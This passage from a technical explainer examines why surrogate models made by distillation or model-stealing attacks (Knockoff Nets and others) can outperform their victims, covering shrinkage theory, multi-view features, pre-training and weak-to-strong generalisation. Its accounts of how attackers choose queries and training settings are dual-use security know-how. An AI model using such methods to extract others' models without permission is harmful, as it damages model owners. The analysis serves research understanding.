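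$$a\,\big(1-\xi(1-a)\big)$$

This is *a*² when ξ = 1 and *a* when ξ = 0, so using the true labels reduces the extra shrinkage. A thief without true labels can only use ξ = 1.

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, studied what happens when the mixing continues forever with the same weight. The fit converges to the ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − ξ) instead of collapsing to zero. In the worked example, putting two thirds of the weight on the true labels in every round gives a penalty of 1/(2/3) = 1.5, which is exactly the retuned teacher. An endless chain of students with a fixed weight below 1 therefore has the same effect as choosing a stronger penalty, but takes longer.

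In one example, a curve was fitted to 11 noisy points from a sine wave, then repeatedly refitted to its own predictions. With no true labels in the refitting, the fit improved and then flattened towards zero. With a quarter of the weight on true labels, it settled within about ten rounds. When the best weight was chosen at each step, one round of distillation gave nearly all the benefit.

The best weight can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, derived a formula for it. If *R*(λ) is the teacher's prediction error and *D*(λ) is the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and of a student trained on the teacher's answers alone, then

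$$\xi^{*} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{R'(\lambda)}{D(\lambda)}$$

If a stronger penalty would reduce the teacher's error, the slope *R*′ is negative and the best weight is positive. If the teacher's penalty is already too strong, the best weight is negative, which pushes the student away from the teacher's predictions to undo some of the shrinkage. With the best weight, the student always beats the teacher unless the two sets of predictions are identical or *R*′ is zero, as it is when the teacher's penalty is already the best one.

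A thief's student learns from the teacher's answers alone. With the same penalty as the teacher, it can improve on the teacher only when that penalty is small enough, and it can do worse when the penalty is too strong. This theory therefore predicts that stolen models should outperform under-regularised victims and do worse than over-regularised ones.

A weight ξ above 1 subtracts the given labels, which makes sense when many of them are wrong. Das and Sanghavi found that with half the Caltech256 labels corrupted, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 increased the student's lead from 8.54 to 10.04 points.

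### Students that beat the best-tuned teacher

In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.61, which reduces the student's error to 0.043. The best-tuned ridge fit has an error of 0.046, so poor tuning of the penalty can't explain all of this student's advantage.

Even a student trained without true labels can have a lower error than the teacher's owner could have obtained by adjusting the ridge penalty. If the owner had chosen λ = 0.7, the teacher's error would be 0.061, and a student trained on its answers with the same penalty would have an error of 0.039. Retraining squares the multiplier, so it falls more steeply from strong directions to weak ones, and no single ridge penalty reproduces that shape. In this example, the student does this well only if the teacher's penalty is too weak.

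Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, showed when such gains are possible. If the true coefficient in a direction is β and the noise variance is γ², the ideal multiplier for predicting on the training inputs is

$$\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\gamma^2/d}$$

Suppose β² has the same value, *z*, in every direction. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ideal shrinkage factor by *d*/*z* then gives *d*/(*d* + γ²/*z*), which is the factor for ridge regression with a penalty of γ²/*z*. The best ridge fit is therefore already ideal, and self-distillation can't beat it. There is also no gain if every direction has the same strength, since both methods must then shrink every direction equally.

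Between these cases, self-distillation can do better because each round has its own adjustable weight ξ. With *r* directions of different strengths, *r* rounds can produce the ideal multiplier in all of them. The gain is greatest when all of the true signal lies in one direction. Pareek and colleagues constructed such problems in which the best ridge fit has an expected error of at least 0.98*r*γ²/*n*, for *n* training examples, while *r* rounds of self-distillation reduce it to at most γ²/*n*. With 100 directions, the error is at least 98 times smaller.

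Results on real data were mixed. On air-quality measurements, two rounds cut the test error from 2.01 to 1.06, while one round cut it only to 1.99. Two rounds also helped on a dataset about aerofoil noise but made no difference on one about household energy use. The weights for air quality were −0.9 and −16.2, so the final student had a weight of 17.2 on the true answers. A thief who has only the victim's predictions can't use these weights, because they require the true answers.

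Dang and colleagues tested a single round on four datasets, and the best student beat the best-tuned ridge fit on two of them. One of the two was again the air quality dataset, where conditions had changed between the training and test periods. On CIFAR-10, using features from a pre-trained ResNet-18, the best student only matched the best ridge fit.

The strongest result so far is in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026), which compares all methods that multiply each direction by some function of its strength, including ridge regression and several other standard methods. The paper assumes large datasets with a similarly large number of input features, where the data vary more along *s* directions than along the rest. Then *s* rounds of well-tuned self-distillation give the lowest prediction error of any such method, and fewer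 rounds never do. If no direction stands out, ordinary ridge regression is best.

The optimal procedure uses a different penalty for each fit, and all but one of the penalties are negative, which makes it very different from a thief repeating the victim's training. A negative penalty can enlarge a coefficient instead of shrinking it. The result therefore shows that self-distillation can do much more than add the extra regularisation Mobahi and colleagues described, when someone with the true labels tunes every part of it.

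### Early stopping

Training for a shorter time can also favour strong directions. Gradient descent starts with all the coefficients at zero and moves them towards the ordinary regression fit. With a step size of η, it multiplies $\hat b$ after *T* steps by

$$1-(1-\eta d)^T$$

In the worked example with a step size of 0.1, two steps bring the strong coefficient to 0.99 and the weak one only to 0.08. The error is then 0.006, far lower than for any of the ridge fits or students above. After 50 steps, the model has fit nearly all of the noise, and the error is 0.158.

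In *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019), Dong, Hou and colleagues argued that large neural networks learn informative patterns first and noise later, so in distillation a teacher that stops training in time passes on mostly the informative part. They also proposed using the network from each pass over the data to help teach the network in the next pass. In their experiments, this improved test accuracy and removed the need to stop early.

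Mobahi and colleagues argue that distillation differs from stopping the teacher's training early. They define early stopping as accepting a higher training error, which in their setting amounts to a single fit with a stronger penalty. In the worked example, no single ridge fit can make the strong direction's multiplier more than nine times the weak one's, because nine is the ratio of their strengths. Each round of distillation multiplies the ratio of the multipliers by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after four fits it is 10.5.

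They also trained fresh networks on CIFAR-10 until their training loss matched that of each student in a chain, but the test accuracies differed. They don't fully answer Dong and colleagues, whose concern was the order in which gradient descent learns patterns. On that question, Lecoiu and colleagues proved that optimally tuned self-distillation has a lower error than gradient descent stopped after any fixed number of steps, provided that at least one direction stands out.

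Early stopping can also let a thief outperform the victim. Suppose the victim in the example trained until it reached the ordinary regression fit, with an error of 0.160. A thief who trains on the victim's answers for two steps gets the same coefficients, and the same error of 0.006, as an owner who trains on the data's noisy answers for two steps. The victim's predictions serve only as a copy of those noisy answers in this case.

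### Where deep networks differ

The theory treats the directions as fixed. This is a good approximation for extremely wide neural networks trained in small steps with squared error, which behave much like ridge regression with a fixed set of basis functions. Ordinary networks learn their features during training, so a student that starts from new random weights may not have the same directions as its teacher. Such a student could learn something the teacher missed, which shrinkage alone can't do because it only rescales what the teacher learned.

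The formulas also assume an explicit penalty and a model that reaches the exact minimum of its loss. Many image classifiers get nearly all their training labels right, which is close to the case of λ = 0, where one round should change little. Yet the born-again DenseNets gained about a point from one round. Cross-entropy may explain part of this, because it leaves some probability on the wrong classes even when the top class is correct, but the ridge formula can't show how much.

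Squared error is also a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the worked example were a classifier that answers "yes" whenever its score is positive. Halving both coefficients would change none of its answers, because only their ratio matters. The weak coefficient is 22% of the strong one in the teacher, 12% in the student and 7% in the third generation, and the correct value is zero. The third generation would therefore usually be the most accurate of the three, despite having the largest squared error. Extra shrinkage would reduce accuracy if the weak direction carried real information, such as the fine markings that distinguish two similar birds.

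Most thieves also lack the victim's training inputs, so they must query it with other inputs. In the ridge model, strength is a sum over inputs, so it grows with the number of queries. If the thief sends 100 times as many inputs and keeps the penalty at 1, the strengths become 900 and 100, and the second round of shrinkage almost disappears. The surrogate's error is then 0.049, nearly the same as the teacher's 0.050. Busbridge and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where larger students stopped outperforming their teachers as the training data grew.

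## Why students depart from their teachers, and when departing helps

A student can beat its teacher only where the two disagree. Shrinkage causes some disagreement, but a student might also learn something its teacher missed. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that, for a certain kind of data, a student can combine what it learns from the images with what its teacher learned.

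### Wheels and headlights

Their theory applies to what they call multi-view data, in which each class has several features and most images show more than one. For example, a network can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and a cat by its eyes or its ears. Suppose 80% of images show both features of their class, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Each image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, such as headlights that look slightly like a cat's eyes.

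A network's random starting weights make it slightly more sensitive to one car feature, say wheels. Training strengthens that sensitivity, and the network soon recognises the 90% of cars with visible wheels. Those photographs then barely affect the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network about headlights, so it memorises them from accidental details. The same happens with cats. The network ends up with 100% accuracy on its training photographs and 90% on new ones.

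Now suppose this network recognises cats by their eyes and becomes a teacher. It gives "cat" a slightly higher probability for a car with eye-like headlights than for a car without them. To reproduce that difference, the student has to learn to detect eyes. If its own random start had already led it to detect ears, it now detects both features.

| Student's start adds a new feature for | Chance | Student's error on new photographs |
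|---|---|---|
| Both classes | 1/4 | 0% |
| One class | 1/2 | 5% |
| Neither class | 1/4 | 10% |

The student's average error is 5%, half the teacher's. The student works like an ensemble of two networks in a single network. It could not learn the teacher's features this way if the teacher returned only class names, because an input's faint resemblances to other classes appear only in the small probabilities.

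### What the proof assumes

Let μ be the share of images that clearly show only one of their class's features (20% in the example). Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single network's test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, and that a self-distilled student's error is at most 0.26μ. The proof covers a two-layer network trained on correctly labeled images from many classes, each with two features that are unrelated to each other and to those of other classes. The two features of a class must be about equally strong, so that the random starting weights decide which one the network learns. If wheels were always much easier to learn than headlights, teacher and student would usually both learn wheels, and the student would gain less.

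The student in the proof also has advantages that a thief's surrogate lacks. It trains on true labels before it trains on the teacher's probabilities. The distillation step caps large scores, which has a similar effect to a high temperature and keeps the faint resemblances visible. Ordinary distillation both raises and lowers the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, but this step only raises them, so the student is never pushed to give up a feature that the teacher lacks.

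A thief who has the victim's training images may not need the true labels, because the victim has memorised the right answers for those images, even for cars without visible wheels. On new photographs, the victim would often get such cars wrong, and its answers would teach the surrogate that headlights don't indicate a car. If the theory is right, surrogates should gain most from the victim's own training images.

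### Evidence for separate features

For each of six network sizes, Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. They averaged the ten networks' outputs to form an ensemble, distilled the ensemble into one network, and separately distilled a single network into another of the same size.

| Network | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled student |
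|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.23% | 79.07% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.67% | 82.25% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.71% | 83.26% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

Networks of the same size had almost the same accuracy, yet averaging them raised accuracy by three to five points, so they must have made different mistakes. Training ten networks jointly as one large model gave little or no improvement, which rules out size as the explanation.

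The gains from distillation fit the theory less well. With two features per class, one teacher should provide about half the gain of a complete ensemble. On average, self-distillation gained 1.9 points, about four fifths of the 2.4 points gained by distilling the ensemble. Some of the gain may come from regularisation, which would help both kinds of student. The ensemble's students also fell well short of the ensemble itself, so they may not have learned all of its features.

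In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether different parts of the same information are each enough to classify an image. They froze the early layers of a trained network, split the channels those layers produce into eight groups, and trained a new set of later layers on each group. For ResNet-28-4, accuracy fell only from 79.10% to 76.88%. An ensemble of the eight scored 82.24%, almost as high as the 82.64% for an ensemble whose members had all the channels.

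They also tried self-distillation on models that can't learn new features and only reweight a fixed set of random ones, much like the models in the shrinkage theory. On CIFAR-10, the student beat the best of ten ordinary models in three of nine cases, and on CIFAR-100 in none of four. This is some evidence against shrinkage as the main cause of the gains in neural networks. It isn't strong, because the best of ten is a demanding comparison and shrinkage helps only models with too little regularisation.

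Repeated self-distillation is a further test, because if every student kept its teacher's features and added its own random choice of features, the error from missing features would halve in each round. Allen-Zhu and Li found that later rounds added very little, as did Pham and colleagues. But the first round gained so little in Pham and colleagues' tests that a second gain half as large would be easy to miss.

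### Students that cannot copy their teachers

Students also disagree with their teachers because training fails to make them match. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students on the teacher's probabilities alone, as a thief would, and measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test images.

In the first experiment, a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits got about 85% of test digits right. An identical network then trained on the first network's answers to hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters, and the two agreed on more than 99% of the test digits. The student was no more accurate than its teacher, as one would expect of a near-perfect copy.

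The result was different for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. A student trained only on the teacher's training images was more accurate than the teacher. Stanton and colleagues then added artificial images made by a network that had learned to imitate CIFAR-100. As they added more, the student agreed with the teacher more often, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. Even with the largest set, the two agreed on less than 80% of test images.

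Matching the teacher more closely sometimes helps the student. When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56s, additional images slightly raised both the student's agreement with the teacher and its accuracy. Such a teacher is much more accurate than its student, so copying it more closely usually improves the student. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

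In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained the teachers on one. Students that learned from the teachers' answers for that half were more accurate than students that learned from their answers for the other half, but agreed with their teachers less. The multi-view theory suggests this pattern for stolen models, though the variance and smoothing accounts don't obviously predict it. A simpler explanation is that the teachers made fewer mistakes on images they had trained on.

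### Why copying fails

The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so in principle it could have matched the teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues checked whether too few examples explained the mismatch, and found that the student often disagreed with the teacher even on the images it trained on. A ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on 95% of its training set when trained with 50,000 additional artificial images, but on 60% when trained with heavy augmentation (rotated, flipped and recoloured images).

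A follow-up experiment used a smaller network, a ResNet-20, to find out why. After 300 passes over the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of its training images. After 5,000 passes, agreement had risen only to 83.3%, and a different optimiser lowered it.

They then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

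When λ, the teacher's share of the mixture, was 0.25 or below, the student converged to a solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a perfect copy exists, but gradient descent finds it only if training starts close enough to it.

This explains why the student and teacher still disagree, but not why the student should be right more often when they do. An optimiser that got stuck at random would add at least as many errors as it corrected.

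### Exaggerated confidence

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students depart from their teachers systematically, usually by exaggerating their teachers' confidence. They compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class for each input, across more than 20 combinations of networks and datasets. In image tasks, if a teacher was unsure about an image, its student tended to be even less sure. In most language tasks, if a teacher was confident, its student was even more confident. Both patterns also appeared in self-distillation, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason.

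They trace this to the same preference for strong directions that makes early stopping work. In linear regression with very small training steps, the multiplier for a direction of strength *d* after a time *t* is $1-e^{-dt}$. A student that learns from a teacher stopped at time *T* gets the product of two such factors:

$$\big(1-e^{-dt}\big)\big(1-e^{-dT}\big)$$

With strengths of 9 and 1, and both models stopped at time 0.3, the student's multipliers are 0.87 and 0.07. If the teacher had stopped earlier, when its strong multiplier was 0.87, its weak multiplier would have been 0.20. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in general, when the two models have learned a strong direction equally well, the student has learned less of any weaker one. They saw the same tendency in small neural networks trained with cross-entropy.

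This is a form of regularisation, and it can both make the student disagree with its teacher and make it more accurate. On CIFAR-100 with some labels deliberately made wrong, a ResNet-56 teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and its student had even less. The student was also about 3% more accurate. Fitting a wrong label depends mostly on weak directions, so the student had moved away from its teacher where the teacher was least reliable.

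The same tendency hurts the student when the weak directions matter. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 to fit all the CIFAR-100 training labels and another to fit only half of them. Distillation helped the first model's student but harmed the second's. Switching to true labels partway through training hurt the first student and helped the second. A thief can't make that switch, so a victim model that hasn't fitted its own training data should be harder to beat.

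They also raise two objections to explanations based on better features. The first is that distillation can help linear models, which learn no features. The second is that on CIFAR-100 distillation helps even when it begins late in training. The second objection does little to weaken the multi-view theory, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, distillation begins only after the student has finished ordinary training.

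### Stolen copies that disagree with each other

Stolen models also show this kind of disagreement. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) used each of two attacks, one of them Knockoff Nets, to steal one victim model per dataset. They then made thousands of variants of each stolen copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, and compared the variants' answers.

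On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim about 96% of the time, and none differed from the original surrogate on more than 4.35% of the images. But at least one variant gave a different answer on 30% or more of the images, and that share rose above 70% when more units were switched off. On a task that uses census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, individual variants differed from the surrogate on up to 10% of people even when few units were switched off.

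So the victim's answers don't determine a single surrogate, and which variant a thief ends up with is partly luck. The 30% and 70% figures overstate the differences between typical copies, because an image counts if even one variant among thousands disagrees. The variants are also alterations of one surrogate, not separately trained copies. Baltz and colleagues measured agreement with the victim, not gains in accuracy, so their results show that a surrogate can differ enough from its victim that it could outperform it, but not that the differences tend to be improvements.

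### Giving both models the same random start

Under the multi-view theory, a student that starts from the same random weights as its teacher should favour the same features, so most of the gain from learning different features should disappear. The shrinkage from regularisation should remain, because the result of ridge regression doesn't depend on where training starts.

Stanton and colleagues ran this comparison with ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100, ten times for each kind of start. Students with fresh random weights agreed with the teacher on 77.17% of test images, and students with the teacher's starting weights agreed on 77.10%. The researchers saw no change in accuracy either. This counts against the feature explanation, but they were studying agreement and don't list the students' accuracies beside the teacher's 70.5%, so it is unclear how large a gain over the teacher remained when students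 shared its starting weights.

Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every student its teacher's starting weights and found that some gains remained. The table compares networks trained on true labels alone with networks that also learned from a teacher's probabilities or from equal probabilities for every class. The last two columns give the best average among three weightings.

| Task | True labels only | With teacher's probabilities | With equal probabilities |
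|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, heavy augmentation | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |

Equal probabilities contain no features, yet they helped at least as much as the teacher in every row, so these gains don't depend on learning the teacher's features. But none of the students started from random weights, and students that did might have gained more.

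Giving a student the teacher's starting weights also doesn't guarantee that it learns the same features. The networks in the first column had the same starting weights as the teacher and saw the same data in a different order, but still disagreed with it on 15% of the TinyImageNet test images. Fixing the order wouldn't remove every difference, since Jagielski and colleagues found that random variation in the graphics processor's arithmetic is enough to prevent identical copies. A better test would compare students with shared and different starting weights, and measure how much accuracy improves when each student's predictions are averaged with the teacher's. If sharing the starting weights works as intended, averaging should help those students less.

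Some researchers have started the student from the teacher's finished weights. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Self-Distillation* (2023), Lee, Song and colleagues trained eight VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100 and tried every pairing of one as the teacher and one as the student's starting point. Students did better when the two were different networks. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), a student that started from its teacher's weights stayed at the teacher's 86.4% accuracy, while one trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

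Both results fit the multi-view theory, but most theories would predict that a student has little to learn from answers it already gives. Object detection also provides a counterexample. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), students that started from the teacher's weights scored 45.6 and those that started from random weights scored 45.2, compared with 44.3 without self-training.

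The stolen Caltech256 classifier and its victim are close to a shared-start experiment. If both started from the same ImageNet weights, as is common, only their final layers began differently. The multi-view theory would then predict a small gain from new features, but the stolen classifier scored 3.8 points higher than its victim.

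## Differences between the victim's training and the surrogate's

A surrogate may also beat its victim because the attacker trained it better than the owner trained the original. The attacker chooses the starting weights, the data augmentation, the length of training and the stopping point, and each of these can change a network's accuracy by several points. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only class names. One surrogate scored 96.67% against its victim's 93.61%, though both had the same architecture. Soft labels can't explain the surrogate's lead because it was trained without them, but it did start from better weights than the victim.

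### Pre-training that the victim lacked

Oliynyk and colleagues trained three victims. Two were ResNet-34s, one starting from random weights and the other from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The third was a SimpleNet, which has about a quarter as many parameters and also started from random weights. They queried each victim with 45,000 of CIFAR-10's training images and trained surrogates on the outputs. The table shows the surrogates that had the same architecture as their victim.

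| Architecture | Victim's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Random | Pre-trained | 93.61% | 96.67% |
| ResNet-34 | Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.49% |
| SimpleNet | Random | Random | 91.76% | 90.27% |

The only surrogate that outperformed its victim was pre-trained, while its victim was not. When both models were pre-trained, or neither was, the surrogate scored slightly lower than the victim.

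The pre-trained victim is also close to the control that was missing from *Knockoff Nets*. It had the same architecture and pre-training as the winning surrogate but learned from true labels, and it scored 0.47 points higher. Pre-training raised the victim's accuracy by 3.53 points, from 93.61% to 97.14%, which is more than the surrogate's 3.06-point lead over the victim without pre-training. The comparison isn't exact, because the surrogate used 45,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and the two networks may have differed in other settings.

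The results for surrogates with other architectures suggest the same conclusion. In the table below, each row is one kind of surrogate, and each column is the victim that labelled the surrogate's images.

| Surrogate | SimpleNet victim (91.76%) | ResNet-34 victim, random start (93.61%) | ResNet-34 victim, pre-trained (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random start | 90.27% | 90.45% | 90.12% |
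| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 96.29% | 96.67% | 96.49% |

The victims' accuracies span more than five points, but each surrogate's accuracy varied by no more than 0.4 points from victim to victim. It depended almost entirely on the surrogate's own architecture and starting weights. This is probably because all three victims gave nearly correct answers for images they had trained on, so every surrogate learned from almost the same labels. A pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogate beat the larger ResNet-34 victim by 1.7 points.

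The pre-trained ResNet-34 surrogate outperformed its victim with fewer than half of the attacker's 45,000 images. It scored 94.73% with 20,000 queries, compared with the victim's 93.61%. With 10,000 queries, it scored 91.91%.

Pre-training was no longer enough for the surrogates to beat their victims when the queries came from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same kinds of images as CIFAR-10. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the pre-trained ResNet-34 surrogates scored 88.73%, 90.15% and 93.28%, between 3.0 and 3.9 points below their victims. The victims' mistakes on unfamiliar images probably explain part of this gap. But the surrogate of the most accurate victim fell furthest behind, so the mismatch between CINIC-10 and the CIFAR-10 test images must matter too.

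Surrogates fall much further behind their victims when the queries are unrelated to the victim's task. Atli and colleagues used pre-trained ResNet-34 surrogates and 100,000 ImageNet photographs to attack two small networks that had been trained from random weights. The surrogate of a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier scored 61.4%, compared with 84.5% for the victim. For a five-layer traffic-sign classifier, the scores were 54.5% and 91.5%. The surrogates scored 23 and 37 points lower than their victims even though they were larger networks with better starting weights.

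### Errors corrected and correct answers lost

Most papers on model stealing don't report enough to separate the errors that a surrogate corrects from the correct answers that it loses, but Oliynyk and colleagues do. They give the joint accuracy *J*, the share of test images that both models classify correctly. If $A_V$ and $A_S$ are the accuracies of victim and surrogate, then

$$\text{corrected} = A_S - J, \qquad \text{lost} = A_V - J$$

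The winning surrogate and the victim were both right on 92.15% of examples (*J*). The surrogate was also right on 4.52% of examples that the victim got wrong (96.67 − 92.15), but wrong on 1.46% that the victim got right (93.61 − 92.15), so its accuracy was 3.06 points higher.

Fidelity *F* is the share of test images on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Subtracting *J*, the share both classify correctly, leaves the share on which the surrogate repeats the victim's error. On the victim's other uncorrected errors, the two models give different wrong answers. The table gives all of these shares as percentages of the test set.

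| Victim | Corrected | Lost | Surrogate's lead | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, random start | 4.52 | 1.46 | +3.06 | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 1.12 | 1.77 | −0.65 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| SimpleNet | 3.25 | 4.74 | −1.49 | 3.59 | 1.40 |

The SimpleNet surrogate corrected more than three percentage points of its victim's errors, but it got even more of the victim's correct answers wrong. The pre-trained victim was hard to beat because it made few mistakes. Its surrogate got 1.77 points of the victim's correct answers wrong, so it needed to correct more than 62% of the victim's errors to outperform it, but it corrected only 39%.

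The breakdown also allows a better estimate of chance than the one possible for *Knockoff Nets*, because it accounts for both models seeing the same test images. If *c* and *l* are the corrected and lost shares and *N* is the number of test images, the standard error of the lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c+l-(c-l)^2}{N}}$$

With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is 0.24 points for the winning surrogate, 0.17 for the surrogate of the pre-trained victim and 0.28 for SimpleNet, so the choice of test images can't explain any of the three gaps. Luck in training could still explain part of them, since Oliynyk and colleagues give only one result per setting.

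### Why the better model is a worse copy

The winning surrogate repeated 21% of its victim's mistakes (1.35 of 6.39 percentage points), compared with 44% for the SimpleNet surrogate and 51% for the surrogate of the pre-trained victim. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that a surrogate copies more of its victim's mistakes when both models start training in the same way.

Their results for the other pairings suggest that the share of repeated mistakes depended on whether the surrogate had the better start, rather than on whether the two starts matched. Pre-trained surrogates of victims with random starts repeated between 19% and 30% of their victims' mistakes. In every other pairing the share was between 44% and 51%, including the one in which a SimpleNet with a random start learned from the pre-trained victim. A shared mistake doesn't prove copying, because a photograph that is hard for one network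 is often hard for another in the same way.

A surrogate disagrees with its victim whenever it corrects one of the victim's errors. If the winning surrogate had instead repeated the errors it corrected, on 4.52% of the test images, its fidelity would have risen from 93.50% to 98.02%, but its accuracy would have fallen to 92.15%. A surrogate that got every test image right would have a fidelity of 93.61%, the same as the victim's accuracy, so any surrogate with a higher fidelity must repeat some of the victim's mistakes.

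Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits fidelity. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, since their comparison with earlier attacks includes one by Pape and colleagues with 94.09% fidelity to a victim that was 93.70% accurate. The tendency explains why the two ResNet-34 victims in Oliynyk and colleagues' work produced surrogates with nearly equal accuracy but different fidelity, 96.84% for the pre-trained victim and 93.50% for the other. Both surrogates were right about most images, so they agreed more often with the pre-trained victim, which was right more often.

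The corrections help a thief who wants to sell a rival service, but one who wants to study the victim's weaknesses would do better with a copy that makes the same mistakes.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers have studied the same effect in language models under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong pre-trained model learns from a weaker model's answers and outperforms it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used weak models as stand-ins for humans to study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

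Their procedure had three steps. They trained a small pre-trained model on true labels for a task and had it label examples that it hadn't trained on. They trained a larger pre-trained model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling. They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling the student had closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

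For the CIFAR-10 surrogate, with the pre-trained victim as the ceiling, this fraction would be 3.06/3.53, or 87%. But that surrogate learned from the victim's answers about its own training images, and those answers were probably almost all correct. The student models in Burns and colleagues' work learned from a weak model's answers about new examples, including its mistakes.

Students trained on weaker models' labels still outperformed those models in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and what the student could achieve with correct labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the weak model was one of the smallest. When predicting which of two chatbot answers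 people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

A student can outperform its teacher without correct labels if it learned enough about the task in pre-training. The weak teacher's labels show the student which task to do, and pre-training supplies much of the ability to do it. Students trained on true labels usually did better still, so the weak teacher's labels had no general advantage over true ones.

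Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller ones, although larger networks have more capacity to memorise them. They suggest that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting other models' errors, at least when training data is limited. That would be consistent with the winning CIFAR-10 surrogate repeating only a small share of the victim's mistakes.

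A simple change to the loss made the students still more independent by rewarding them for being confident in their own predictions, even where these contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest weak model and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A thief could use the same method, since it requires no true labels. The method helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, which is the usual case for a surrogate with the victim's own architecture.

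The larger models in these experiments had more parameters as well as more pre-training, so the results don't isolate pre-training. Their pre-training text may also have included material similar to the test questions. To address this, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The weak model was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from images without class labels, using a method called DINO. The students again did considerably better than AlexNet.

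### Theories of why the student wins

Most theories of weak-to-strong generalisation give the student some advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) sorts them by that advantage, which may be greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. The earlier linear examples, where students outperformed teachers because the ridge penalty λ was poorly tuned, belong with the differences in regularisation.

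*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses how pre-training can give a student an advantage over its teacher. It models a task as requiring a hard skill, which is useful across many tasks, and an easy skill, which is specific to that task. The student has learned the hard skill in pre-training, and the teacher has learned the easy one from labels. The student then picks up the easy skill from the teacher's imperfect answers and so has both, but too much training on those answers can make it forget the hard skill.

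*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. It gives the example of a student model with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. This is possible if the student could already correctly answer some questions that the teacher gets wrong.

Such gains may require pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves for a simplified model that a student can outperform its teacher if pre-training places it close enough to a good solution. The student then improves until the teacher's systematic errors stop further progress. In tests on hundreds of checkpoints from language model pre-training, the ability to outperform a weak teacher appeared fairly abruptly.

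Geometry offers another explanation, one that links the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. Suppose the student can represent only certain functions, that the true function *f* is one of them, and that any average of two of them is another. Training chooses the function *S* closest to the victim *V* in squared distance. The angle at *S* between the directions to *V* and *f* is then at least 90 degrees, which gives

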